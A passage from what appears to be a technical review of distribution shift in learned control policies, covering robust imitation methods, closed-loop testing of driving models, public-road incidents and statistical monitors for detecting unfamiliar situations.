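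These examples are hypothetical, and the success rates above don't show how likely they are. The benchmarks count completed tasks, so a gripper that closes on air and one that closes on a hand would each count as one failure. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that such benchmarks focus on generalisation rather than speed, repeatability or safety. Fang and colleagues warn of "significant risks to safety" but report no injuries. To estimate the danger, researchers would also have to record contact forces, collisions and near misses.

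### Adding a controller that resists disturbances

Some changes, such as wind or a heavier load, push a robot off its path without changing its goal. Control engineers have long-established methods for handling such disturbances, which can sometimes provide guarantees that plain cloning lacks. According to the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), engineers can keep an imitating controller within its limits despite copying errors by adding safety margins or by replacing each unsafe action with a permitted one.

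In the two-part method of Gahlawat and colleagues, the learner copies the expert's actions and also how those actions would change if the state were slightly different, which teaches it to correct small deviations. A second controller predicts the machine's next state from a model, treats the difference from the measured state as a disturbance, and adjusts the command to cancel the slower part of it. They prove that

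average distance from the expert's path ≤ copying error + disturbance error

The bound on the copying error shrinks roughly as log(n)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so increasing n from 20 to 200 cuts the bound to about a sixth. More demonstrations don't reduce the disturbance error. The proof assumes that the expert keeps the system stable and that the engineer knows how fast the disturbances can grow. The researchers tested the method on a simulated system with four state variables. In 100 runs with disturbances, the learned policy alone became unstable, while the two parts together kept the system close to the expert's path.

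In *Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning*, Aboudonia and Hovakimyan (2026) extend this to a simulated drone that learns from ten demonstrations to fly a horizontal circle with a radius of 0.8 metres. They prepare the policy for the worst distribution of states within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the expert's path. This distance measures how far states have to move to turn one distribution into another. Unlike the KL divergence in Mandal's method, it allows for states that never occur in the records.

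Training also penalises the policy if the drone's next position is too close to an unsafe region. The required margin is

margin = ρ × √(number of limits / tolerated risk)

The drone had two limits, one in each horizontal direction. If ρ were 0.02 metres and the tolerated risk were 5%, it would have to plan to stay about 0.13 metres from each limit, more than six times ρ.

The disturbances were waves added to the drone's commanded path, with amplitudes of 2 to 2.5 centimetres in each horizontal direction, or about 3% of the circle's radius. With the basic learned policy, the drone entered the unsafe region even without disturbances, and with them it also strayed from the circle. Adding the second controller brought the drone closer to the circle, but it still entered the unsafe region. Only the full method kept the drone out of that region, by leaving the expert's path near the limits.

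The safety guarantee is weaker than the formula suggests because it holds only if ρ is large enough. The researchers chose ρ by experiment, since calculating it depends on the policy they had not yet trained. The penalty also discourages unsafe positions but does not rule them out.

The method also requires information about how the expert's actions would change in nearby states. A program that acts as the expert can provide this, but a person's demonstrations usually don't. If a robot has learned to reach for the wrong object, resisting disturbances only makes it reach for that object more reliably.

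### Correcting the policy while it runs

In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control*, Yoon and Seo (2026) first train a policy on expert demonstrations and on lower-quality records that cover more situations. A second network estimates how expert-like each recorded action is, and the policy copies the more expert-like actions more strongly. The policy then keeps learning after deployment.

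They tested the result on four simulated robots, adding random noise of size σ to the state that the policy received. The table shows average scores before the policy learned anything during use, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Noise (σ) | Ordinary cloning | Yoon and Seo's offline training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| 0.05 | 53.9 | 82.2 |
| 0.1 | 26.0 | 67.3 |
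| 0.2 | 5.8 | 49.8 |

At the highest noise level, the ordinary clones did little better than random. For the simulated two-legged robot Walker2d, the score was 1.3.

Once in use, the policy learns further only if the states it meets have looked unfamiliar for more than 20 steps. The program then adds the robot's recent actions to the data, again giving more weight to those that look expert-like. This improved the scores further. Waiting for a lasting shift worked better than updating all the time and cut training time by about 54%. The robot needs no human help, but nobody checks whether the actions it learns from are right. The method has no safety guarantee, and the researchers did not test it on a real robot. Guo and colleagues did run their plug-insertion system on one, but it relied on people taking over.

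If a robot gets a new kind of camera, its old policy may be unusable. Byrd, Blevins and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as Observation*, therefore train an additional policy that receives only its recent actions and rewards. It steers a simulated racing car based on whether the reward rises or falls, so it works equally well when the view changes from a flat map to a three-dimensional scene. It can then replace the human expert in DAgger to train a new policy that uses the new images.

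In three simulated tasks, this reward-only policy reached between 66% and 95% of the performance of a policy with full information. It performs poorly on complex tasks. When moving a point towards a target, it achieved 99% of the best possible reward in one dimension but only 57% in six. It also needs an informative reward at nearly every step. A simulator can calculate this reward from the car's exact position on the track, but a robot in a new home would need another way to measure its progress.

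## Learned drivers on unfamiliar roads

A driving policy encounters changed scenes, as a robot arm's policy does, but it also controls a car moving at speed among people who react to it. Trials on public roads are dangerous, so researchers often judge driving policies by comparing their plans with recorded human driving. However, a policy whose plans match the recordings very well may still be unable to turn a corner.

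### From logs to a driver

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) describes a typical clone. Each training record contains a camera image, the car's speed, a route command such as "turn left", and the steering, throttle and braking the driver applied. A neural network learns to produce the same controls from the image, speed and command. It needs the command because a picture of a junction doesn't show which way the driver wants to go.

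The driver in this case was a program with complete information about CARLA, a simulator widely used in driving research. The researchers recorded 100 hours of its driving in a town with 2.9 kilometres of road. Many newer systems produce a plan instead of controls. The plan is usually the car's positions over the next few seconds, and a separate controller follows it.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

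In open-loop testing, the policy receives a recorded scene, and researchers compare its plan with what the human driver did next. A common measure is

average displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T) / T

where d₁ is the distance between the planned and recorded positions at the first time step, and so on up to step T. In closed-loop testing, the policy controls a car, usually a simulated one, and what it sees next depends on what it has just done.

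Suppose a policy drifts 20 centimetres to the right every second. In an open-loop test, the next recorded image shows the car back in the middle of the lane, because that is where the human drove. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off course after five seconds, and its camera shows a view that is rare in the logs. Open-loop testing therefore misses the compounding mistakes that Ross and Bagnell analysed.

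*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that open-loop measures often penalise acceptable alternatives to the recorded action, and that recorded traffic doesn't respond to the car. Closed-loop results are also limited because they depend on the controller and the simulator. Another survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), treats open-loop scores only as auxiliary evidence because they can't measure recovery from errors.

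The mismatch between open-loop error and closed-loop driving has been known for years. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) cites experiments in which the mean squared error of a policy's outputs correlated at only 0.39 with closed-loop success, although some other open-loop errors reached more than 0.6. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a small network that matched the best open-loop results on a well-known dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road.

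Wang and colleagues compared published results for seven systems and found no significant relation between displacement error and closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst driving score. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.60 for hitting a vehicle.

A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, checks whether a four-second plan is safe and makes progress:

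score = no collision × on the road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

A plan that leaves the road scores 0, however close it is to the human's. This score ranked eight systems almost as a closed-loop benchmark did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. SafeDrive had the best collision score but fell from third place to fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for driving too slowly. Eight systems are a small sample, and even an accurate ranking doesn't show that the best of them can drive.

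### Plans that turn and cars that don't

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) tested this with ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM's recorded turns, the plans of four leading models succeeded 86–95% of the time. The researchers then had six models, including these four, drive 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators built from real driving records. The models passed 36% of the turns on average, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. The table shows the percentage of turns passed in each simulator by some of the models, the researchers' own policy and the recorded human drivers.

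| Driver | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| WA-JEPA | 9 | 33 | 68 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 66 | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 54 | 41 | 51 |
| Gao and colleagues' policy | 76 | 56 | 47 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 89 | 88 |

Models did best in the simulator that their developers had trained them on or reported results for, passing 64% of turns there and 36% in other simulators. In failed turns, the car usually left the road, hit something beside the road, or didn't take the turn. It hit another vehicle in one out of ten failed turns.

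The failures came from small errors in the car's direction. Gao and colleagues tested models on turns they normally passed, but rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. Between a fifth and a third of the turns then failed, but only when the car was rotated to one side, which differed between models. Uncorrected, a 4-degree error puts a car 1.4 metres off course after 20 metres. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres had almost no effect.

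They also took 71 failed turns and rotated each plan, typically by less than 2 degrees, to cancel the car's error in direction. The car then completed 36 of the turns without incident. When they rotated the plans by the same angle in a random direction, it completed only three. The models could plan a turn from a human driver's position, but they often failed to correct the errors that arose when they drove the car.

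DAgger, which trains a policy on the states it reaches itself, should help with this. Gao and colleagues started with an open-source lane-keeping model and retrained 5% of its parameters. In the AlpaSim simulator, its pass rate rose from 19% to 51% after training on logs and to 76% after DAgger. It also improved in the two simulators it had not trained in, from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Without the examples from its own driving, the pass rates in those two simulators would have been 9 to 15 percentage points lower, so most of the improvement there came from other parts of the training.

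Training the policy to recover from artificial errors was less useful. The policy learned to correct the kinds of deviation in the training examples, but it did not pass more turns when it drove by itself.

### Why cloned drivers stay stopped

Some driving policies trained to imitate recorded driving stop at a red light and never set off again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem and attribute it to the correlation between speed and throttle in the logs. A stationary car nearly always stays still in the next moment, so a policy can learn to apply no throttle when its speed is zero.

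Suppose a car waits at a light for 30 seconds while a computer saves ten records per second. The driver stays put in 299 of the 300 records and pulls away in one. A policy that stays put whenever its speed is zero matches the driver in 99.7% of these records. On the road, it never pulls away from a stop, because its speed stays at zero until it applies the throttle. The policy uses a result of braking as a reason to brake, as with the brake light in de Haan and colleagues' example.

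The researchers trained clones on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. With more data, the share of trips that failed because the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds rose. In most conditions, the clones trained on 10 hours drove best, probably because the additional hours mostly repeated the same common behaviour.

As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to estimate the car's speed from the image, to encourage it to use visual signs of whether a car should be moving, such as a green light or a clear road. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to set off. Results also varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The network from one run often hit other vehicles,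 while the network from another kept stopping for no reason.

Learned drivers still stall. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 stalled on 30% of the turns in HUGSIM, and garage stalled on 17%. But these systems are far more complex than the clones of 2019, and the tests don't establish whether they stall for the same reason.

### Roundabouts, hills and odd turns

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) tested whether drivers that had learned in one simulated town could handle new kinds of road. Two earlier methods, learning by cheating and the deep imitative model, had succeeded almost 100% of the time in a second town, but that town had much the same kinds of road as the first. The researchers therefore built the CARNOVEL benchmark, which has roundabouts, hills, turns at unusual angles and a busy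 town, and trained every driver only on records from the first town.

The table shows the percentage of trips in which each driver reached its destination without an infraction. In learning by cheating, a camera-based driver copies a teacher that receives exact information from the simulator, and the table includes both.

| Method | Odd turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
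| Conditional imitation learning | 65.7 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Learning by cheating | 0.0 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| Its teacher | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 65.5 |
| Deep imitative model | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| New method, average score | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| New method, worst score | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

Out of 50 roundabout trips per method, the earlier methods succeeded on 0–10 (0–20%) and the best new one on 21 (42%). The teacher failed on every roundabout although it didn't have to interpret camera images, so poor vision can't fully explain the failures. In the busy town, the teacher did slightly better than both versions of the new method.

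Filos and colleagues write that learning by cheating and the deep imitative model both had success rates of "almost 0%" on roundabouts, but their table gives 8% and 20%. Their results show that success in one new town is poor evidence of success on a new type of road. They don't show that the learned drivers did worse than random choice, because the study didn't test a random driver.

### Robust imitative planning

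The new method, robust imitative planning, trains several networks on different random samples of the same records. Each network k estimates q_k(y | x), the likelihood that the expert would follow plan y in scene x. The networks' estimates should be similar in a familiar scene, because they have all learned from similar examples, but may differ in an unfamiliar scene, where the data does not constrain them.

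The version that uses the worst score picks the plan with the highest value of

lowest of the networks' log q_k(y | x) + log p(goal | y)

The second term favours plans that end near the destination. The other version replaces the lowest score with the average. Suppose three networks give these scores to three plans that all reach the goal:

| Plan | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Worst | Variance |
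|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −10 | −8 | −10 | 14.9 |
| B | −9 | −1 | −7 | −9 | 11.6 |
| C | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 0.2 |

A driver with only network 1 would choose A, and one with only network 2 would choose B. The new method chooses C, which no network scores as very unlikely. The system measures novelty by the variance of the scores for its chosen plan, so it would raise no alarm in this example. If even the best available plan had a high variance, the scene would probably be unlike the training data.

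This protects the car only if at least one network gives the dangerous plan a low score. All the networks may have learned the same mistake, as with the ten doors.

To test whether the variance could warn of a crash, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes for each method that ended in a crash, and measured the uncertainty four seconds before impact. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 56 metres in that time. The variance was a useful warning sign, but the likelihood from the deep imitative model's single network was not. All the crashes happened in a simulator, and because the test used only scenes that ended in a crash, it can't show how often such an alarm would interrupt ordinary driving.

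The researchers also compared plans with recorded drives in Boston and Singapore. In Boston, the worst-score version had an average displacement error of 3.29 metres, against 3.64 for the deep imitative model. But this was an open-loop test, and the researchers couldn't control how far the test scenes differed from those used in training.

Unlike DAgger, a variant called AdaRIP hands over to an expert only when the variance, its measure of uncertainty, exceeds a threshold. The car then follows the expert's plan, which the program adds to the data and uses to update the networks. In the experiments the expert was CARLA's autopilot, and success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. Filos and colleagues warn that the method may need many demonstrations and that learning a new road can make the networks perform worse on old ones.

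### What changed scenes do to newer drivers

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measured the effect of unfamiliar scenes more precisely, with 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. The table shows the percentage of routes that each driver completed successfully.

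| Driver | Familiar scene | Changed scene | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24.0% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based program | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8% |

The seven learned drivers' success fell by 22.8% on average. The rule-based program's success barely fell, but it receives exact information from the simulator, and the researchers had extended it to handle the new scenes. Its result shows that the routes can be completed, but not that rule-based programs handle unfamiliar scenes better.

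For the four strongest learned drivers, the researchers also calculated the harmonic mean of the driving score and success rate. It fell by 7.2% when the car had to slow down or stop for something unfamiliar, by 33.6% when the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when the car had to do something rare in the training data, such as wait in front of a completely blocked road.

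Many failures suggest that the drivers had learned to rely on markers instead of recognizing free space. PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects, yet its score at some roadworks fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. For TransFuser++, removing the sign cut the score from 33 to 0. The scores of all four drivers fell from about 100 to 0 when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the road. TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though its laser scanner measures distances.

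Performance has improved quickly since then. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left existing driving models unchanged and added a system that can take over their steering, speed or both. A vision-language model proposes tasks such as passing an obstacle, and separate planning programs carry them out. Coding agents improved these programs by analysing earlier drives.

The fairest figures for unfamiliar scenes come from a version of the system that the team froze before working on Fail2Drive. It raised the average success rate across familiar and changed routes from 64% to 82% for a model called AutoMoT, and from 67% to 80% for SimLingo. The team then revised the system using Fail2Drive, so many of the scenes were no longer new to it. With the revised system, AutoMoT reached 89%, SimLingo 92%, and a third model, BridgeDrive, 96.5%.

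On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of short routes that the team also used for development, AutoMoT with the added system had a driving score of 97.7, slightly above that of a rule-based expert with exact information. On Longest6, which the team never used for revisions, the same combination scored 52, up from 25 for AutoMoT alone. The gap between the two benchmarks is partly due to the scoring, because penalties multiply and a longer route gives a car more chances to incur them. The lower score still matters, because passengers take long trips too.

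### Knowing when to stop

The driving score can reward a car for doing the wrong thing. Suppose two parked cars block the road 40% of the way along a route. A policy that stops there gets a score of 40, while one that hits a parked car while pushing through and then finishes the route gets 100 × 0.60 = 60.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found this in practice. They narrowed the gap between two parked cars in steps until it closed. Where the gap was too small, SimLingo never stopped and had an average driving score of 52.2, while the drivers that always stopped scored between 37.8 and 40.6. To separate good decisions from bad ones, they propose

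decision accuracy = ½ × (share of passable cases passed without contact + share of blocked cases in which the car stops)

In a second type of test, the car had to turn across oncoming traffic, and a gap too short for a safe crossing counted as blocked. A policy that always stops has an accuracy of 0.5, and so does one that chooses at random, with equal probability, between stopping and a perfect pass.

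| Driver | Decision accuracy | Average driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 0.74 | 79.8 |
| TFv6 | 0.60 | 75.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 (three versions) | 0.47–0.56 | 70.4–72.6 |
| TransFuser++ | 0.49 | 59.5 |
| HiP-AD | 0.44 | 70.4 |
| SimLingo | 0.28 | 63.0 |
| BridgeDrive | 0.26 | 71.8 |

SimLingo and BridgeDrive are clearly below 0.5, the chance level, and HiP-AD is slightly below it even allowing for the margin of error. These results apply only to deciding when to stop, not to driving as a whole. BridgeDrive succeeded on 85% of Fail2Drive's routes, far more than a car with random controls could.

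TFv6 and TransFuser++ both stopped at every blocked gap between parked cars, but this did not carry over to oncoming traffic. TFv6 waited for only 6 of the 29 unsafe gaps in traffic, and TransFuser++ never waited. The rule-based expert waited 13 times, so this test is hard even with exact information.

In another test, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but left enough room to pass, and the expert hit it in all 36 runs. TFv6 and BridgeDrive, which had learned from the expert's demonstrations, also hit it in every run. They may have copied the expert's habit of passing too close, though the experiment doesn't prove this.

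Bulat and colleagues also show that single runs in CARLA are unreliable. When they repeated one run five times with the same settings, the driving score was sometimes 53.7 and sometimes 32.2.

### Incidents on public roads

Investigators would need to know which part of the software chose the action and what its training data contained before they could blame a real incident on learning from logs. Companies rarely publish either, and a commercial system usually combines learned components with written rules, maps and remote staff.

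The best-documented recent case involves school buses. US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In December 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall over a software fault that could make its cars pass such buses. It had told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, that all affected cars had received a fix by 17 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), the regulator has since found that most of the incidents it identified happened after that date.

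NHTSA opened a new inquiry into school-bus violations by Waymo vehicles in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Its recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

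The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it, because the period after it may have been longer or the cars may have driven more miles. NHTSA has yet to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Stopped school buses are probably uncommon in driving logs, which would make a learned component less reliable around them, but a fault in a written rule could have the same result. So far, no public evidence links these incidents to learning from logs.

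During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at junctions with dark traffic lights and held up traffic. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge in requests had caused delays. If that is right, the immediate cause was a shortage of human help rather than a habit copied from logs, although the stops resembled the inertia problem.

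The main case involving poor visibility is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.4 million cars after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA set out to examine whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. A camera blinded by glare gives any policy too little information, whether or not the policy learned from logs. The crash reports alone are not enough to distinguish this problem from a learned tendency to keep driving at normal speed.

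## Detecting a shift before acting

A learned policy outputs an action even when the situation is unfamiliar, so designers often add a separate monitor. The monitor computes a score from what it can observe and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The shifts it can detect depend largely on when it runs.

### When to check

Before a hospital uses a sepsis dosing policy trained on another hospital's records, staff can compare their own charts with those records. This can reveal differences in patients, monitors or treatment habits without putting anyone at risk. But their own charts may contain few of the states that the policy would lead patients into.

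Just before each action, a monitor can flag a patient who is much smaller than any in the records, or a proposed dose that clinicians rarely gave to patients in that state. But it can't detect that the drug is half as strong as the policy assumes, because the dose hasn't taken effect yet.

After a few steps, the monitor can compare the patient's response with the one predicted from the records. A weaker drug shows up as a smaller rise in blood pressure, but by then the patient has had some wrong doses. Five steps take half a second for a robot that acts ten times a second, but 20 hours for a patient treated in four-hour steps.

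### Scores for a single situation

A simple score measures how far a situation is from the average of the records:

distance = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current measurements, μ is their average in the records, and the matrix Σ describes how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. Suppose the measurements are height and weight, with a correlation of 0.8. A patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both gets a distance of 2.5. A patient of the same height whose weight is 1.5 standard deviations below average gets 22.5, because that combination is rare even though neither measurement is rare on its own.

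Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* that this score, the Mahalanobis distance, assumes that the records form a roughly elliptical cloud. If the records come only from adults and newborns, the average patient is the size of a child, so a ten-year-old would get a low distance even though the records contain nobody of that age.

A density score avoids this by estimating p(x), how common similar situations are in the records, and using −log p(x) as the score. But similar records become scarce as the number of measurements grows. If a tenth of the records resemble a patient on any one measurement, and the measurements are independent, only one in a million resembles the patient on six measurements. Neural networks can estimate densities for images, but Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret warn in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic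 Filtering* (2026) that one common type of network often gives anomalous images a higher likelihood than normal ones.

Monitors for image inputs usually use features, the numbers a neural network computes from an image, instead of pixels. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) feed a robot policy's features into a network g with fixed random weights. A second network f learns to reproduce g's output on successful runs, and the monitor's score is the gap between the two outputs, ‖f(x) − g(x)‖. The gap tends to be larger for unfamiliar inputs because f was not trained on them.

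Another score is the error a network makes when it compresses an input and rebuilds it, which is assumed to be larger for unfamiliar inputs. Mittag and colleagues note that a flexible network may rebuild unfamiliar inputs too well for this to work. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses a diffusion model's rebuilding error to detect unfamiliar actions, and raises an alarm when the error exceeds that of 99% of familiar samples. It detected large changes to the actions almost perfectly but small ones less reliably.

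Robust imitative planning measures how much an ensemble, or set of models, disagrees about driving plans. The same kind of score works for other predictions:

disagreement = average over the models of (prediction − mean prediction)²

Suppose five models predict a patient's blood pressure after a dose. For a patient similar to those in the training data, they predict 59, 60, 61, 62 and 63, so their disagreement, measured as variance, is 2. For an unfamiliar patient, they predict 45, 52, 60, 68 and 80, and the variance is about 150. But the variance stays low, even for an unfamiliar patient, if all the models have learned the same mistake.

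The error of a learned dynamics model needs the outcome as well:

error = smallest value over the predictions of (observed next state − prediction)²

If the familiar patient gets the half-strength drug, blood pressure might reach only 52. The ensemble's disagreement is still 2, because neither the patient nor the charted dose is unusual. But the closest prediction was 59, which is seven points too high, so the squared error is 49. This score depends on an accurate model, and a seven-point shortfall is unremarkable if normal responses vary by ten points.

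### Harmless surprises and invisible shifts

An unfamiliar input isn't necessarily dangerous. Rolland and colleagues give the example of a fly landing on the table where a robot is working. The robot may never have encountered a fly, but it can carry on.

FIPER, a detector developed by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if unfamiliar observations and uncertain movements both persist over a short period. To measure uncertainty, it samples many possible movements from the policy and calculates their entropy, which stays low if the movements fall into a few distinct groups. Variance would be misleading because it can be high even for a competent robot that may pass an obstacle on either side.

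Rolland and colleagues use a vision-language model to check whether an anomaly threatens the task. For each suspicious image, the model also receives a matching image from a demonstration, a description of the task and a map of the unusual areas. In a soldering example, this filter removed false alarms but also removed alarms for a few real failures.

The unfiltered score was only moderately accurate. On the researchers' own dataset of ten household and industrial tasks, its AUROC was 0.705, compared with 0.652 for the best earlier method. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so random guessing gives 0.5.

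A dangerous change can also leave every input looking normal. If a hospital decides to aim for survival at 90 days instead of survival to discharge, its charts stay the same, and so does any score computed from them. Hidden confounders and the new meaning of the stickers at the second parcel depot don't show up in the inputs either. A policy that has misjudged which task it faces may also encounter only familiar situations.

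In these cases, a monitor needs other information, such as the outcomes of past decisions, a sample of correct answers or an explicit statement of the new goal.

### Comparing two sets of records

Before deployment, a two-sample test can check whether old and new records plausibly come from the same distribution. One version trains a classifier to tell them apart, then tests it on records it hasn't used. Suppose the test set contains 100 old and 100 new records. If the distributions are the same, the classifier should be right about half the time. If it labels 120 of the 200 correctly, the distributions probably differ, because guessing would do that well only about 0.3% of the time.

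Other versions compare a single statistic, such as the difference in average blood pressure. An analyst can pool the records, shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times, and recalculate the difference each time to see how large a difference chance alone could produce. If only 1% of the shuffled differences are as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

The choice of variables determines what the test can detect. Comparing patients' states can reveal new kinds of patients, but to detect changed dynamics, the analyst has to compare what happens after patients in the same state receive the same dose.

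A serious shift can go undetected in a small sample. At the usual 5% threshold, and with plentiful old records, about 32 new patients give an 80% chance of detecting a change of half a standard deviation in one measurement. Detecting a change of a tenth of a standard deviation with the same probability would take about 785. With very large samples, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters as well as its p-value.

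Testing many measurements makes false alarms more likely. With 38 independent measurements, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 86%. Dividing the 5% by 38 keeps the overall chance below 5%, but makes small shifts harder to detect. The records also have to be independent. A thousand images from ten robot runs are closer to ten independent observations than to a thousand.

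### Monitoring over time

Repeating an ordinary test makes a false alarm more likely. If a hospital tests new data every day at the 5% level, and the daily results are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days.

A classic method for continuous monitoring is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Mittag and colleagues write it as

gₜ = max(0, gₜ₋₁ + eₜ − ν − k)

where eₜ is the latest reading, such as a prediction error, ν is its normal average, and k is an allowance for random variation. Suppose ν is 1, k is 0.5, and the alarm sounds when g reaches 4. A lasting rise in the readings from 1 to 2 adds 0.5 at each step and triggers the alarm after eight steps. A single reading of 4 adds 2.5, which drains away over the next five normal steps.

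CUSUM works better for lasting shifts than for isolated ones. Its threshold sets the average time between false alarms. If monitoring continues long enough, a false alarm is almost certain.

Another type of sequential test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It works like a series of fair bets. Suppose that 10% of readings are high under normal conditions, and the monitor bets that the rate has risen to 30%. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 3 after each high reading, and multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, after each other reading. If nothing has changed, the expected multiplier is

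0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.7/0.9 = 1

A stake that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If the rate has risen to 30%, the alarm takes a little over 20 readings on average, though three high readings at the start would trigger it.

The guarantee holds only if the chance of a high reading stays at 10% regardless of the earlier readings. Successive images from one robot run violate this condition, but taking one reading per run may satisfy it.

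### Setting a threshold from successful runs

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from examples without assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution. Suppose a robot completes 50 successful runs. The engineer records the highest score in each run, sorts the 50 values, and uses the 46th lowest as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 51 values, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is 5/51, or just under 10%.

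A lower false-alarm rate requires more calibration runs. With five runs, the highest threshold they can set is the highest of the five scores, and a new run exceeds it one time in six. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robot monitors that keep learning after deployment, had only five calibration runs for its real robot, so it reports no false-alarm rate for that robot.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new runs could swap places without changing the probabilities. A shift breaks this assumption. It may raise the scores of successful runs and make false alarms frequent, or leave the scores of dangerous runs below the threshold. Even without a shift, the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures.

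Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested failure detectors on real robots in unfamiliar conditions. The tasks included folding a towel that started out crumpled, with an unfamiliar spatula next to it, and cleaning up a spill with a towel of a new colour. With thresholds set in familiar conditions, some detectors flagged nearly every successful run. Some of these runs may have deserved a warning, because the robots also moved more slowly and jerkily in the new conditions. Thresholds set using successful runs in the new conditions worked better, but someone had to collect those runs first.

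A threshold can also fail when the monitored policy changes. *CURA* (2026) reports that the false-alarm rate of a monitor for AI agents that operate computers tripled when a more advanced model planned the agent's steps. The monitor's scores were still better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.717, but the old threshold no longer suited them.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* updates the threshold during use. Its false-alarm rate was 8–9% across simulated test suites, while a fixed threshold's rate reached 23% in one of them. But when several changes occurred together, the updated threshold still gave false alarms in 19–37% of successful runs. The updates also have to use successful runs only, so a person or an automated system must judge correctly which runs succeeded. In one suite, updating after every run cut the share of failures detected from 94% to 29%, probably because high scores from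 failed runs pushed the threshold up.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that 1% of episodes are shifted, and that a detector flags 95% of shifted episodes and 5% of ordinary ones. In 10,000 episodes there are 100 shifted ones, of which it flags 95. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

The share depends heavily on how common shifts are:

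| Shifted episodes | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
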